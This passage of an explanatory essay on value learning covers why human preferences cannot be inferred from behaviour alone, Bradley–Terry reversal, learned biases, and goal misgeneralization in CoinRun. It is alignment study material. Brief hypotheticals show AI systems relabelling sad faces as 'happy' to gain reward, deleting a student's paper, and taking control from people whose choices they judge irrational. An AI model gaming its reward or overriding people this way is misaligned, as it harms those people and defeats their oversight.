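| 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest | Change nothing |
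| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest | Make her do anything else |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows her usual routine | Anything at all |
| Run −3, sleep −2 | Halves any benefit or cost that comes later, then picks the lowest | Keep her from running |

Most people would choose the first row. In the evening both benefits are in the future, so the run beats the sleep by 1.5 to 1. In the morning the sleep is immediate and the benefits of running come later, so the sleep wins by 2 to 1.5. But all five rows predict the same behaviour, so watching Nora for longer wouldn't rule any of them out.

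Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because we can pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. The AI can't play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible AI could lose under any reward.

### The simplest explanations

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Regularisation is one way of applying it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

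Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nora's behaviour is a million bits long. Any reward and planner that explain her behaviour can reproduce it once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the reward and planner together must take at least 999,900 bits.

The explanation in the fourth row comes close to this minimum. Its planner is the million-bit program plus a line that makes it ignore the reward. The second row needs the same program plus a rule that gives 1 point for doing what the program outputs, and the third row adds two minus signs. So all three are within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible explanation, even though none of them gives useful information about what Nora wants.

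The fifth row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first row. However long the sensible explanation is, its reversal is only a few bits longer or shorter, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems:

- A penalty on running time doesn't remove the fourth row, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the behaviour program itself.
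- A penalty on the reward alone favours the fourth row, which has the simplest possible reward. A penalty on the planner alone favours the second and third.
- Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex excludes all three, but not mixtures of them. For example, one could explain Nora's weekdays by the fourth row and her weekends by the second.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

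Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the useless ones, though unlike the rest of their argument, this is a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanations in the second and fourth rows don't need such details, because in them Nora never makes a mistake.

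People disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about lotteries, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the verdict on a choice depends on who judges it and when, it must depend on information that isn't in the behaviour.

One objection is that these arguments show only that the sensible explanation is long, not that it is longer than necessary. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain goals, beliefs and biases. In that case the useless explanations would have to contain the sensible one, so they would be slightly longer. The other part of the objection is that the same reasoning would stop physicists from finding the laws of nature, since they can always move information from the laws into the initial conditions.

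The first part of this objection is strong, and nobody knows how short the shortest program for a human being is. But the objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the original even if the original is the simplest.

The comparison with physics is weaker. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong considers two physical theories that will always make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one we use. An engineer would build the same bridge with a doubly negated theory of gravity. With preferences the choice matters a great deal, because the AI takes only the reward from the explanation and tries to maximise it. If it used the doubly negated explanation of Nora's behaviour, it would keep her from running.

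### Reversing a Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model has a planner too. It assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher utility. Adding a number β to the formula makes this assumption visible:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

The standard model sets β to 1. The prediction depends only on β times the gap, so very different people can produce the same answers.

| β | u(A) − u(B) | Chance of choosing A |
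|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The second row shows the familiar problem that the unit depends on how erratic the person is. In the third row, she values B more but tends to choose A. If we reverse the signs of β and every utility, every predicted probability stays the same, and so do the held-out accuracy and the calibration.

Regularisation doesn't help separate preferences from mistakes, because a squared penalty is the same for a score and its negative. For ten wins in a row, a penalty of half the squared gap between the scores gave a gap of 1.63. With β at −1, the same penalty gives a gap of −1.63 and fits the data equally well.

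The fit can also attribute choices entirely to habit and give every option the same utility. Suppose each option has a second score, which measures a habit of choosing it regardless of its value. Moving the entire gap of 1.63 from the utilities to the habits wouldn't change the predictions, and a penalty on the utilities alone would favour doing so. A penalty on the squares of both gaps would split the total gap equally between preference and habit, whatever the person actually prefers.

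**The analyst assumes before the fit that people tend to choose what they value, and their choices can't confirm or refute this.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by held-out accuracy, calibration and what happens when a system uses them. Only the last of these would differ between a model and its reversal, which flips the scores and assumes that people tend to choose what they value less. People would hate the responses of a system trained on the reversed scores and would say so, but under the reversed explanation their complaints count as praise.

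Researchers who work with paid labelers sometimes allow for reversed answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and labelers' reliability together, describes an earlier model as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models with rewards r and −r. Suppose 80% of answers follow r and 20% follow −r. The true rewards could be r, with 20% of answers reversed, or −r, with 80% reversed. Both explanations give the same predictions. With a crowd, the analyst can reasonably break the tie by assuming that most labelers are trying to answer correctly. A single person's answers offer no such majority, so the analyst has to make an assumption about her.

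### Preferences that might be biases

Nobody seriously believes that people systematically choose what they value least, so it is safe to assume that β is positive. The same ambiguity is much harder to resolve when only part of a choice might be a mistake.

Suppose a model fitted to a woman's choices between answers adds 1.2 to an answer's score for a confident tone and 0.8 for being correct. It predicts that she will pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. An AI should give her the confident wrong answer if her liking for confidence is a preference, but the correct one if it is a bias. Both explanations use the same two numbers and predict the same choices, and neither is simpler in a way that helps decide between them.

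Separating preferences from mistakes takes a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. They also note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better, so better predictions can't settle which attribution is right.

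### Looking inside the head

Armstrong proposes defining preferences by a person's mental models, since explanations that predict all the same behaviour can differ on what happens in her brain. He and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose.

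In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but Alice's thinking would reveal which one she has. With the first goal, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. With the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

This avoids the theorem, which covers only behaviour, but the AI still has to work out what the symbols in Alice's brain refer to. It can check a pattern for "winning" against the hands she wins, but it has no separate record of goodness to check a pattern for "good" against. It could check whether the pattern predicts smiles, relief or choices, but then it would be assuming that those are signs of value.

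### Assuming that people are mostly rational

A more common answer is to assume that people usually do what is best for them, with random errors. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it treats every systematic mistake as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. An AI that assumes only random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

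Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the AI attributes her late nights to a weakness for short-term rewards, it may conclude that she enjoys writing at night. It might then delete her paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Knowing a person's bias, however, can make her choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would walk away from a hole whichever reward she preferred, so her choice would not reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so her choice does reveal it. This helps only if the AI already knows she is an optimist.

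### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They created 12 artificial demonstrators that moved around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator acted perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. A neural network learned how the demonstrators turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then inferred the rewards on grids where the rewards were unknown.

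To get around the theorem, they tried two extra assumptions. One was that the AI knows the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps and can learn the demonstrators' biases from those. The other was that the demonstrators are close to rational, so the network starts as a copy of a perfect planner and then adjusts to their behaviour.

The second column below shows the share of the possible reward an AI got by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all demonstrators. The third shows how often the model predicted the perfect demonstrator's next move on new maps with the same rewards but different walls.

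| Planner | Reward achieved | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed to be rational with noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned on maps with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The model with no assumption about rationality predicted behaviour better than any other, including the behaviour of the biased demonstrators, but its rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrators wanted. An analyst who chose among these five models by held-out accuracy would have picked the only one that failed in this way.

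The two successful methods worked because of what the researchers added. Starting from a perfect planner regularises the model towards rationality, not simplicity. The known rewards were available only because the researchers had created the demonstrators. For a real person, someone would have to decide which situations make her goals obvious. Her goal may be obvious when she is looking for the way out of a burning building, but she may not reason there as she does when choosing a career. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

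Learning the planner also reduced performance, because the network only approximated good planning. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner did almost as well for most of the biased demonstrators, but recovered less than 9% for two of the noisy ones. On these maps, ignoring noise did far more harm than ignoring bias. One likely reason is that an AI could do well just by finding the best square and staying there. Real decisions are rarely that simple, and the experiment involved no real people.

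Even correctly separating preferences from mistakes creates a problem. If an AI concludes that Nora really wants to run, it can increase her reward by making the alarm impossible to switch off. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising the right reward would gain by taking control away from an irrational person. They add that their formalism doesn't yet include self-determination.

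### Recent models of imperfect choice

Newer work often models one kind of error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that people notice only part of what matters when they compare two options. For example, someone may prefer the shorter of two contracts because she missed a clause in it. The goal is to recover the "deliberative reward", the evaluation she would make after processing all the relevant information.

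This is a sensible target, but the paper defines it as the evaluation that the person in charge of the project wants her to apply under the intended criterion. That definition explicitly includes a normative assumption and raises the question of who should be in charge when the utility function is supposed to be hers.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* lists other models that add terms for labelers' biases. Such a term can improve the fit, and if the analyst is right to call it a bias, removing it from the utilities makes them more accurate. But the data determine only the size of the term. For example, a model with a term for long answers would fit equally well whether the analyst called the term a bias or a taste for detail.

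A more flexible model of choice doesn't remove the ambiguity. It could match people's true choice probabilities more closely than the Bradley–Terry fits that Pukdee and colleagues studied, but two explanations that predict the same probabilities will always match them equally well, even if their utilities are opposites.

### Two goals that fit the same examples

Even if an AI knew which answers were mistakes, it could learn the wrong goal from the correct ones. Two concepts may agree on every example but disagree in new situations. For instance, several rules sorted red cubes and blue eggs the same way but sorted purple objects differently.

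Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the moment when concepts that matched in training stop matching. On AXRP, he describes an AI that earns a reward for pictures labelled "happy". In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". Later the AI learns to change the writing, so it can produce sad faces with "happy" written on them. Its training doesn't determine whether these pictures deserve a reward.

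The simplest concept that fits the data may be the wrong one. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal of making more such videos fits the data perfectly. Armstrong expects actual human happiness to be a slightly worse explanation, but he thinks an AI with a good model of the world could still find it easily. He says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it.

His remedy is for the AI to produce several candidate goals when it notices that two features that used to appear together no longer do. Unlabelled examples can show which features to consider. Suppose the training images show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve or edge could also tell the two kinds of image apart. If new images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead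 join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the AI should consider different candidates.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

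More varied training reduces the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to look for it everywhere. The equivalent for human values is to ask about cases where two concepts differ, such as asking someone who values both her health and her organs about healthy cyborgs. But the designer has to know what to vary, which is harder with human values than in a game with one coin.

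Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal after training instead. Their method, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Train the agent on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without giving it any reward.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones and produce two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the end and getting the coin.
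4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, then train the agent on the goal that the person picks.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that received no human choice and maximised the average of the two goals. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
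| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent can win more than half the levels by accident as it moves right, so the gains over the first row matter most. Standard training adds 3.6 percentage points and ACE adds 16.2. With this many levels, chance differences between levels can't explain the gap. In one level, the ACE agent also turned back for a coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

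The evidence has limits, though. ACE is proprietary, and two of the paper's five authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI, a company working on concept extrapolation. The ACE agent trained on levels of the new kind and the standard agent didn't, so that training may account for some of the gain. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. We can't tell whether it was pursuing the wrong goal or just playing badly, without results for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward.

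### What people still have to decide

The human choice in CoinRun supplied only one bit of information. Armstrong thinks two bits would be enough to exclude the three useless explanations of behaviour, but other explanations that are nearly as bad would remain. An analyst who supplied enough information to exclude those too would have more or less written down the right explanation by hand.

Some candidates can be ruled out without a human decision. AXRP's host imagines someone who wants a high bank balance until the record of all Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low balance afterwards. Armstrong would ignore such a switch unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. Occam's razor does work here, because the switch adds a complication that no evidence supports.

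Averaging candidate utility functions can also avoid the need to choose between them, as it did for the prudent agent. Armstrong suggests, as a placeholder for a better method, adding the logarithms of the candidate values, so that an AI gains little by pushing one very high and loses a lot by letting another fall close to zero. Many different exchange rates between art and human lives would then lead to a world with plenty of both. But he accepts that this fails when two candidates are directly opposed. The average of a utility function and its negative is zero for every outcome, so an AI that considered them equally likely would have no reason to do anything.

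A person has to choose among the remaining candidates. This was easy in CoinRun, because anyone who has played such games knows what the coin is for. But if the AI offered Wei Dai two ways of extending "conscious" to unfamiliar physical systems, he might not know which to pick.
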